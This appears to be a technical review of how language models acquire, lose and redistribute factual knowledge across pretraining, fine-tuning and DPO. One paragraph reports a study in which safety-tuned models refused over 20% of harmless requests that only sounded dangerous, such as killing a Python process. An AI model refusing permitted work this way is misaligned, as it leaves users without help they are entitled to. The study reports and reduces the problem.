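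$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j W^{\top} g$$

If "Zhu" gets 1% of the attention, it gets a fiftieth of the correction it would get at 50%. Most of the correction goes to words like "degree", which appear in everyone's biography and so can't identify one person's major. Attending to the name also does little to improve predictions while the lookup table is nearly empty, so the attention layer has little reason to shift toward it. Both parts therefore learn slowly at first, much as the two layers did in the Markov chain experiments on induction heads.

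### Training with borrowed attention

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference model at several points in training. They then trained a new model from the same starting weights, but at every update they replaced its attention patterns with those one of the saved copies produced for the same text. When the copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

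This is a stronger test than the attention patching in Pythia described earlier, because the new model still had to fill its lookup table from scratch. It shows that poor attention patterns were delaying the rest of the learning. The patterns from updates 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because by then the reference model had learned to focus on the words that reveal the kind of attribute. That focus is enough to reach the baseline, but it directs errors away from the name.

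The patching replaced every layer's attention patterns at once, so it doesn't show which step was the bottleneck. Direct measurements point to the third step. Attention from the end of the name to its other parts developed within a few hundred updates, while attention from the point of prediction to the name grew throughout the plateau. These measurements are only correlational, and a head can attend to a token without passing on anything useful. A recurrent model, which has no attention heads, also had a plateau. The general problem is probably connecting an error with the earlier word that could have prevented it, which transformers do with attention.

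### Common people, rare people and the order of training

If a model needs repeated appearances to build this route, it should build it sooner when some people appear often. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequencies uneven with a power law, in which the $i$-th most common person appears with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the exponent, not an attention weight. At $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often. With 64,000 people, the most common 1% of people account for about 23% of the biographies at $\alpha = 0.7$ and about 60% at $\alpha = 1$.

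The plateau was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population. More extreme values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. But unevenness slows the last phase, because the model must also learn the rare people to do well on the whole population. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the rarest person appears only about 10 times in the standard run instead of 32. Uneven data therefore helped most when the plateau would otherwise have taken up much of the run, either because there were many people or because training was short.

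Changing the mixture during training avoids much of this trade-off. The researchers trained first on a subset of the people, to get through the plateau quickly, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, this reached 94.9% accuracy. For comparison, a model trained on only 83,000 people for the whole run got 97.7% of those people's attributes right, which is 63.3% of the full population's. The benefit therefore didn't come just from having fewer people to learn.

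Zucchet and colleagues suggest using synthetic data at the start of pretraining, because the final model retains little of the specific data it sees before the plateau ends. Later evidence is discouraging. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit of starting with synthetic data shrank as the amount of natural text grew. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating that text worked better than any of the tested schedules that used synthetic data. But the study measured general prediction of English text, so it could have missed an advantage for factual recall alone.

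### Why varied wording makes facts retrievable

These biographies change each time they appear, which is important. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, devised the original version of the task, which used biographies of 100,000 people. They pretrained a model with 124 million weights on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half.

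| Biographies of each person | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, always in the same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly after 540 passes but could answer few questions. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. The employer classifier's accuracy was only about 2% until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate before any of the attributes appeared.

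The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the text before it. A birth date, birthplace, university and major together identify one person, so this works perfectly on the training text, but a question gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences makes such combinations unreliable and leaves the name as the best clue. The only attribute the model could often recall was the date of birth (33%), which always came straight after the name in the single biographies.

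Not every person in the training data needs several biographies for the model to recall facts about them. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text hadn't changed. Adding general English text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect. The plateau experiments offer a partial explanation, since the model can use the celebrities to learn how to retrieve a fact from a name, then do the same for everyone else.

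This may also help explain a disagreement that *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points out between studies of paraphrasing. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, paraphrases ended up no better than exact repeats. Their models had already trained on text about many real people, so they may have learned to attach facts to names before they saw the first invented passage. A model trained from scratch on one biography per person starts without that ability. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

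The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The model seemed to learn facts from the questions first and then connect them to the biographies.

### Biographies mixed with web text

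The plateau alone doesn't explain the sharp cutoff, described earlier, that Gu and colleagues found when they mixed biographies with web text. Zucchet and colleagues' model learned from about 32 biographies per person. A small model in the mixing experiments still failed after about 3,000 per person, though it had five times as many people to learn about. As the share of biographies in the mix fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion at first, then at least exponentially.

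Gu and colleagues turn their explanation, competition for limited capacity, into a formula. Suppose a model with capacity $M$ has a loss on web text of $C + A M^{-\beta}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Giving web text one more unit of capacity then reduces its loss by about $\beta A M^{-\beta-1}$. Storing a biographical fact in that unit reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears, so the fact is worth storing only above a threshold frequency:

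$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-(\beta+1)}$$

If all the biographies are equally frequent, they all cross this threshold together, and recall jumps from almost nothing to most of the set. When biographies made up 30% of its training text, a model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the facts, but at 40% it recalled 80% of them. The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. The loss on web text implies an exponent $\beta + 1$ of 1.28, and the measured value was 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that are 55% less frequent.

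Deleting data can therefore increase what a model learns. The 410-million-weight model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but when the researchers kept a random 56.25% of them, its accuracy rose to 39.8% because each remaining person appeared often enough to cross the threshold. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

Gu and colleagues used a gentler method on real Wikipedia biographies. They added very short versions that contained just a name, birth date and occupation, which raised each fact's frequency without using much text. The model learned twenty times as many facts when the short versions totaled 30% of the original biographies' length.

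### Comparing two countries

A model may also have to combine two facts, as in "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that models use two shortcuts before they learn to answer such questions correctly. They first choose the country that the training text mentions more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one.

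To identify the strategy at each checkpoint, the researchers predicted the model's own choices with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\!\left(b + w_n \ln\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the mentions of each country so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true areas, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. They asked about each pair in both orders, so $b$ measures any preference for one position. A strategy is important if the regression predicts the model's choices much less accurately without its term.

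They trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text plus a small share of correct comparisons. Choosing the more common country peaked at around update 200 in every case, but what followed depended on that share:

| Share of comparison sentences | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Choice by position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Choice by position, then correct comparison from about update 2,500 |
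| 1% | Correct comparison within the first 1,000 updates |

At the 1% share, the model also learned to compare pairs that the researchers had left out of the training sentences, so it hadn't just memorised each answer.

The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models, which trained without added comparisons. The 32-billion-weight model began to compare areas correctly at about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model at about 1 trillion. The two smaller models never did, though their test scores can be misleading. OLMo 2 1B scored 67% after 5 billion tokens, fell to 44% by 693 billion and ended at 61%. Larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often, which explains at least part of its early score.

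To test whether the model was following name frequency or partial knowledge, Chan and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as those asking for the smaller country or the earlier date, where the more common name is usually wrong. At the 32-billion-weight model's first checkpoint, frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of question, which covered topics including films, people and universities. Those 15 included eight of the nine reversed kinds, so the model was following frequency and not partial knowledge.

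### How far the results carry over

The sequence of phases in OLMo 2 is the best evidence that small experiments on synthetic data can predict something about large models. The phases came in the same order as in the small experiments, although some questions skipped one. Their timing differed, and nobody changed OLMo 2's training data to test whether the phases had the same cause.

A large model probably doesn't go through a separate plateau for every new fact. Ordinary text mentions some people so often that the attention patterns for recalling facts from a name could form early, and the model could then reuse them for people mentioned less often. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of one group of people after another, it learned the later groups more easily. OLMo also assigned higher probability to invented facts from the first exposure. But neither result shows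 these patterns forming during training on natural text, where the loss keeps falling for other reasons and would hide a plateau in recall. New kinds of fact could also require new attention patterns and cause further plateaus.

The mixing results have somewhat more direct support. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, Gu and colleagues found that larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly as a power law would predict. They used Wikipedia page views as a crude estimate of how often each subject appeared. They expect sharp transitions to be less visible in real collections, because facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that 360-million-weight models trained on natural text learned inserted facts at rates consistent with the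 artificial experiments. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that nobody has shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining. The best exponent of 0.6 to 0.8 and the 30% share of biographies warrant the same caution.

Advice about balancing data carries over least well. Chan and colleagues found that evening out how often countries appeared weakened the frequency shortcut and made models learn correct comparison sooner. They cite the biography study as also finding that balanced data shortens the plateau, but that study found that balanced data lengthens it. Differences between the two tasks could explain the conflict. There are only about 215 countries, so each appears many times even when mentions are spread evenly, and a model can use a country's frequency to guess its size. The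 biographies cover tens of thousands of people, so each person appears less often, and the frequency of a name is unrelated to that person's birthday. Evening out the country mentions also meant choosing different passages, which may have changed more than the frequencies.

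## Teaching new facts after pretraining

Developers often want to add facts to a model after pretraining, such as news from after its pretraining text ends or a company's own records. They can fine-tune the model on questions and answers, or continue pretraining on new documents. Both methods can damage the model's existing knowledge, although some facts that seem lost are still stored.

### Known and unknown facts in fine-tuning

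In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the common worry that fine-tuning a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to make things up (hallucinate). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

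| Group | When the model was right | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
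| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "Unknown" label is an estimate, because a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time when sampled randomly has about a one-in-five chance of never giving it in all 160 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen. A linear formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

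$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. For a dataset with half of each, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all.

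The model learns more unknown examples the longer it trains, so the formula alone can't separate the harm done by new facts from the harm done by long training. A second experiment separated the two by deleting the unknown examples, and without them 50 passes of training did little damage. In the most extreme case, where the model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

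Stopping training early prevents most of this damage, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it protects old knowledge without adding much. Fine-tuning seems more useful for helping a model use facts it has partly learned than for teaching it new ones. Training on "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" ones.

The study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, so it doesn't show why the model gets answers wrong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two explanations from earlier research. A fine-tuned model may answer any unfamiliar question the way it learned to answer unfamiliar ones in its training data. The new answers may also become more likely in unrelated contexts.

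### Confident answers about unseen people

The synthetic biographies make hallucination and forgetting easier to measure. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Its loss on them stayed near the no-knowledge baseline during the plateau and rose above it once the model began to recall the people it had trained on. From then on, its confident wrong answers were worse than guesses based on overall frequencies.

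The model was still less confident about people it had not been trained on than about people it had, so low confidence was some indication that an answer was false. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. They suggest that the gap in confidence might narrow as a model learns about more people, because new names would more closely resemble names it has already seen.

When the researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about new people, its recall of facts about the original 64,000 people dropped sharply within a few hundred updates, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the drop worse. The loss on the original people rose almost to the level expected of a model that knew nothing about them, though the model still got some of their details right.

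The damage seems to come from learning new names, not from resuming training alone. In another run, the model was accurate on 8,000 frequently mentioned people but got only about half of the details right for 120,000 others. Fine-tuning on the 120,000 raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%, with no sudden loss elsewhere.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Replay helped the model regain part of its lost recall later but did much less to prevent the initial drop.

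### Where the damage occurs

A model recalls a biography by attending to the person's name and looking up the associated facts, so fine-tuning could disrupt either step. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed while recall collapsed. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention to map 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. When they taught it new pairs, it too lost the old ones quickly and learned the new ones slowly. They concluded that the damage was mostly in the feed-forward layers.

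This evidence is indirect. The small network shows that feed-forward layers can forget in this way, but not that they did so in the transformer. An attention pattern also shows only which tokens a head attends to. Separate value and output weights determine what the head copies from those tokens, and these weights could change while the pattern stays the same.

Later work suggests that they do. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet (2026), saw a similar collapse in a transformer with no feed-forward layers. In a version with feed-forward layers, they restored one group of weights at a time to its state before fine-tuning and measured how much of the change behind the collapse disappeared. Restoring the feed-forward weights removed 46% of it, and restoring the attention value and output weights removed 47%. Restoring the weights that determine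 which tokens each head attends to removed only 3%. The damage is therefore mostly in the parts that write information into the residual stream, which include the value and output half of the attention mechanism.

### Continued pretraining on new documents

Continued pretraining uses ordinary documents instead of questions, and recent studies of it disagree. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, from January 2026, used up-to-date Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. After each pass through the text, the researchers asked ten questions about each subject and scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

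In the longest run, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the 100 main pages for 100 passes. Its loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Its factual score rose from 30% before training to 37–38% at passes 3 to 5, then fell to 20–23%. The loss did not reflect this drop, so a developer who relied on the lowest loss would have chosen a bad checkpoint.

However, the collapse comes from a single run. On a larger set of 9,171 pages, the same model reached 40% by pass 4 and was still at 40% after pass 10. OLMo 7B, on the same larger set, rose from 41% to 45% and then fell to 35%.

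Part of the decline may also come from the models losing their chat habits. All of them had already learned to follow instructions, and the training text was plain prose. Llama 3.2 1B sometimes scored as low as 21% on SocialIQA, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. This suggests that it had stopped giving answers in the required form, which could have lowered its factual scores too.

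Öncel, Ali and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026). They continued training six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They then asked true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after that date. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight, rose by an average of 0.043 for newer events and 0.027 for older ones. Five of the six models improved on each set. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of their starting values.

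| | Wikipedia run that collapsed | Öncel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | One instruction-tuned model | Six base models |
| Text | 100 pages | 6 billion tokens in the main runs |
| Passes | 100 | Usually 1 |
| Peak learning rate | $1\times10^{-4}$ | Best near $3\times10^{-5}$ for Gemma 3 1B |
| Older material | Revised pages on the same 100 subjects | Most pages came from addresses crawled before |

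The last row is probably the most important. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the newer crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. Many of the other pages probably repeated text from the original training data, so training on the new data also involved replay. Öncel and colleagues give this as the main reason older knowledge improved. They didn't train on entirely new text for comparison because most models' original data is secret, so they couldn't have known what to leave out.

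The learning rate also matters. In nine runs with Gemma 3 1B, factual scores peaked near $3\times10^{-5}$ and fell sharply at the highest rates. But a lower rate isn't enough to prevent forgetting, since OLMo 7B declined in the Wikipedia study at $1\times10^{-5}$. Gemma 3 1B scored the same after about seven passes through the 6 billion tokens as after one, so repetition isn't always harmful. LoRA doesn't seem to be the cause of the forgetting either, because Öncel and colleagues got similar results with and without it, although they applied it to more of the model. The most likely cause is the narrowness of the Wikipedia text, but nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

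Their own results also contain plenty of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo 2 7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons of models and settings, the shares of gained and lost answers followed

$$\text{lost} \approx 0.60 \times \text{gained} + 0.025$$

so each extra correct answer came with about 0.6 new errors. Some of these changes must be noise, since a model that is guessing between true and false can switch either way after a small change in its weights.

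The true-or-false gains are also weak evidence of new knowledge. OLMo 2 7B improved by 16.7 points on older events but only 12.2 on newer ones, so it must have become better at true-or-false questions in general. The multiple-choice results are more convincing, because five of the six models gained more on newer events than on older ones. Both sets of results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried two to nine learning rates per model and reported the best result.

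### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the right one stored. Palit and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought back abilities that had seemed lost. Researchers call this apparent loss spurious forgetting. In Palit and colleagues' own experiments, the model began to recall old facts again while training only on new ones.

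Researchers first taught a small transformer about 4,000 invented people in two groups, A and B. They split the possible cities, employers and other answers into two halves, and used one half for group A and the other for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A fell to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A only declined slowly.

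To explain the collapse, the researchers used a simplified network in which each fact has a key, a vector that stands for its subject:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns the key of an old fact $a$ into an internal vector $h_a$. During training on new facts, this vector moves at approximately the rate

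$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal vectors, averaged over the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$, so all the old facts move in the same direction. What happens next has three stages:

1. All the new answers are in B's half, so their errors push in a common direction and $\bar\delta$ is large. The shift makes every answer in B's half more likely, and these answers overtake the correct ones for group A.
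2. A normalisation step keeps each vector at a fixed length, so a large shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, it needs that part to answer correctly, and training reverses the shift. Group A's answers come back.
3. Each new fact also makes small changes that affect the old facts differently. Nothing reverses these, so they build up and cause lasting loss.

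Measurements in the transformer support this account. When recall was 12%, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of the old facts. Subtracting the average change in the model's scores for group A removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

### The test on OLMo 2 1B

A model trained on real text might not behave like this, so Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B with 422 old facts, 87% of which it could recall. They fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people or real products whose manufacturers it couldn't name. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

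Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, because the training documents made the model more likely to continue with an answer instead of some other phrase. The facts it gained were those for which it already ranked the correct answer above the alternatives. In the runs with invented people, recall then collapsed, recovered a little, and declined again. In the runs with real products, it fell more slowly and never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because a product gives a clue to its maker, as a car model does to its carmaker. On this account, the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts, so training doesn't undo it.

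To see whether the old facts were still there, the researchers took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its strongest single direction:

$$W \leftarrow W - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$ is the largest component of the change, found by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength. This component accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

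| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. After 400 updates on real products, the model had dropped from 87% to 55%, and the edit restored 24 of the 32 lost points. About three-quarters of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access. For invented people, the share was about two-thirds.

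The edit also removed much of the new knowledge, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. But it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% for the model when ordinary training on real products first reached 66% recall of the new ones.

This is good evidence that spurious forgetting can be large in a real language model, but it comes from one small model and from new facts chosen to have different answers from the old ones. The result also doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. The cities and employers of their new people apparently came from the same lists as those of the old people, and Palit and colleagues found only slow forgetting under that condition. Zucchet's model had to store facts about 16 times as many people, which may have made those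 facts easier to disrupt.

### How to tell hidden facts from erased ones

Accuracy on the old facts can't separate the two, but several other measurements can help:

- **Ranking.** If the correct answer still comes first among answers of its own kind, the fact is probably stored.
- **Further training on new facts.** If old facts return without replay, the model must have kept them, since the new text doesn't contain them. The real products show that stored facts don't always return in this way.
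- **Removing the shared change.** If this restores old answers and removing a random direction doesn't, the facts were hidden.
- **Replaying some old facts and testing others.** Testing the replayed facts would prove little, because the model may have learned them again.

In the simplified network, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest level that recall of the other 112 reached from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. This kind of replay helps with facts that are temporarily hidden but does little for facts that are slowly wearing away.

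These tests are better at showing that a fact survives than that it is gone, because a better method might still recover a fact that they all miss. Gekhman and colleagues did not run tests like these, so some of the fall from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known facts may have been reversible.

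## How preference tuning moves probability between answers

Many of the old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments were still stored, but other answers had become more likely. Preference tuning deliberately changes how answers rank, yet it often makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the answer.

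DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a preferred answer, $y^+$, with a rejected one, $y^-$, to the same prompt, $x$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The margin $m$ is how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has grown since the start of DPO.

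The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's falls by 30, the margin is 20 and the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer. The formula allows this drop but doesn't explain why it happens.

### How an update on one example affects another

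Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of an update into three factors. If the model trains on example $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, its log-probabilities on another example, $o$, change by

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the push from the trained example. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals the model's probability for each token minus a target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the correct token has a probability of 25%, the update raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.75. At 99%, the increase is proportional to only 0.01, so the push shrinks as the model learns.

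$K$ measures how similarly the model processes the two examples. It is large if the weight change from an update on $u$ also changes the scores on $o$. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, training on 4s also affects predictions for 9s, because the two look alike.

$A$ turns changes in score into changes in log-probability. Since the probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens.

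DPO pushes up on the preferred answer and down on the rejected one, and each push has its own $K$. Both pushes are multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

### How answers to one question spread to another

To test these ideas, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 500 million and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. During training they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. For a question about removing cigarette smell from a room, the answers included the preferred and rejected ones, rewordings of both, an unrelated training answer about new video games, and the preferred answer with its words scrambled.

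Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the preferred answers throughout training. The probability of rejected answers and rewordings generally rose a little and then fell. According to Ren and Sutherland, learning the preferred answer also makes similar answers more likely, but this effect weakens as $G$ shrinks during training, until it no longer makes up for the probability that the preferred answer takes from all the others. Scrambled answers, which have little in common with normal English, became less likely from the start.

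The probability of answers to other training questions kept rising, although the model never saw those answers paired with the question being tested. The probability of similar answers from outside the training set rose only briefly. A model might therefore reuse phrases from one question's answer when answering another, which could contribute to the factual errors after fine-tuning described earlier. However, the whole answers still had log-probabilities below −100 nats, so the model would almost never produce them in full. The experiment does not show how often models reuse phrases in practice.

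Answers can be similar in this sense even if their meanings have little in common. Training on one answer written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT answers, whatever they were about.

The same kind of spread can make a model refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused over 20% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The measured similarity between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that sounded dangerous was high and stayed fairly stable during training.

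Lu and colleagues then added an earlier training stage that pushed apart the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. This result is better evidence for the role of similarity than the measurement alone. One of their five tests used the same 250 harmless prompts as the added stage, so the other four are a fairer check.

### The squeezing effect

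DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning because it also pushes answers down. To see what this does, take a model that chooses between a few one-token answers, and hold its internal vectors fixed so that only the scores change. A step of size $s$ against answer $r$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\; (i \ne r), \qquad \Delta z_r = -s\,(1-p_r)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. This is the ordinary training step in reverse. Training an answer up lowers every other score in proportion to its probability, so training it down raises the others in the same proportion. The most likely answer gets the biggest boost.

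Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 pushes down the third. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e^{\Delta z}$ and divide by the total, 1.750:

| Answer | Before | Change in score | Before × $e^{\Delta z}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 1.410 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.321 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

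The second answer loses probability even though its score rose, because the first answer's score rose more. Nearly two-thirds of the probability the first answer gains comes from the second answer, which the update didn't target.

For a small step, the change in log-probability of any answer other than $r$ is

$$\Delta \ln p_i \approx s\,\Big[p_i - \Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_r\Big)\Big]$$

An answer therefore gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_r$, which is 0.505 here. This threshold is higher when the model's probability is concentrated on few answers and when the rejected answer is already unlikely. If the same step pushes down the first answer instead, the threshold is below zero, so both of the other answers gain, giving probabilities of 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06.

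Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they prove that the most likely answer other than the one pushed down always gains probability. The effect may help explain why DPO tends to work better when the model itself wrote both answers (on-policy) than when they come from a fixed dataset (off-policy). A rejected answer written by a person or another model is often one that this model would hardly ever give.

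### Both answers fall during DPO

In the DPO experiments, the margin between the preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as intended. The probability of the preferred answer typically rose at first and then fell, while that of the rejected answer fell faster. Rewordings of the preferred answer lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, so the model was learning the preference. But in the off-policy runs, every kind of answer the researchers tracked eventually became less likely.

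Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by tracking the most likely token at each position as the model read through the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data. In the comparable supervised run, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose only from −130 to −90 nats. Probability was moving to whatever the model already favoured, which may not be a good answer. They suggest that this concentration also makes models repeat themselves.

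Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the fall during DPO steeper. This fits the squeezing effect, since longer fine-tuning concentrates the model's probability and makes rejected answers less likely. Both stages used the same learning rate in these runs. Developers usually choose a lower rate for DPO, which reduces the problem.

The early rise and later fall may depend on how gradients from different prompts combine. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes positive gradients as scattering and negative ones as uniting. Positive gradients raise the probability of a different answer for each prompt, while negative gradients tend to shift probability towards the same likely tokens, so their effects can add up across the dataset.

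### Training on the rejected answers first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this with Qwen1.5 1.8B on Anthropic-HH. They fine-tuned one copy on the preferred answers and another on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then gave both copies the same DPO training. Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, compared their replies to about 1,000 test questions:

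| Passes of DPO | New method preferred by GPT-3.5 Turbo | New method preferred by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

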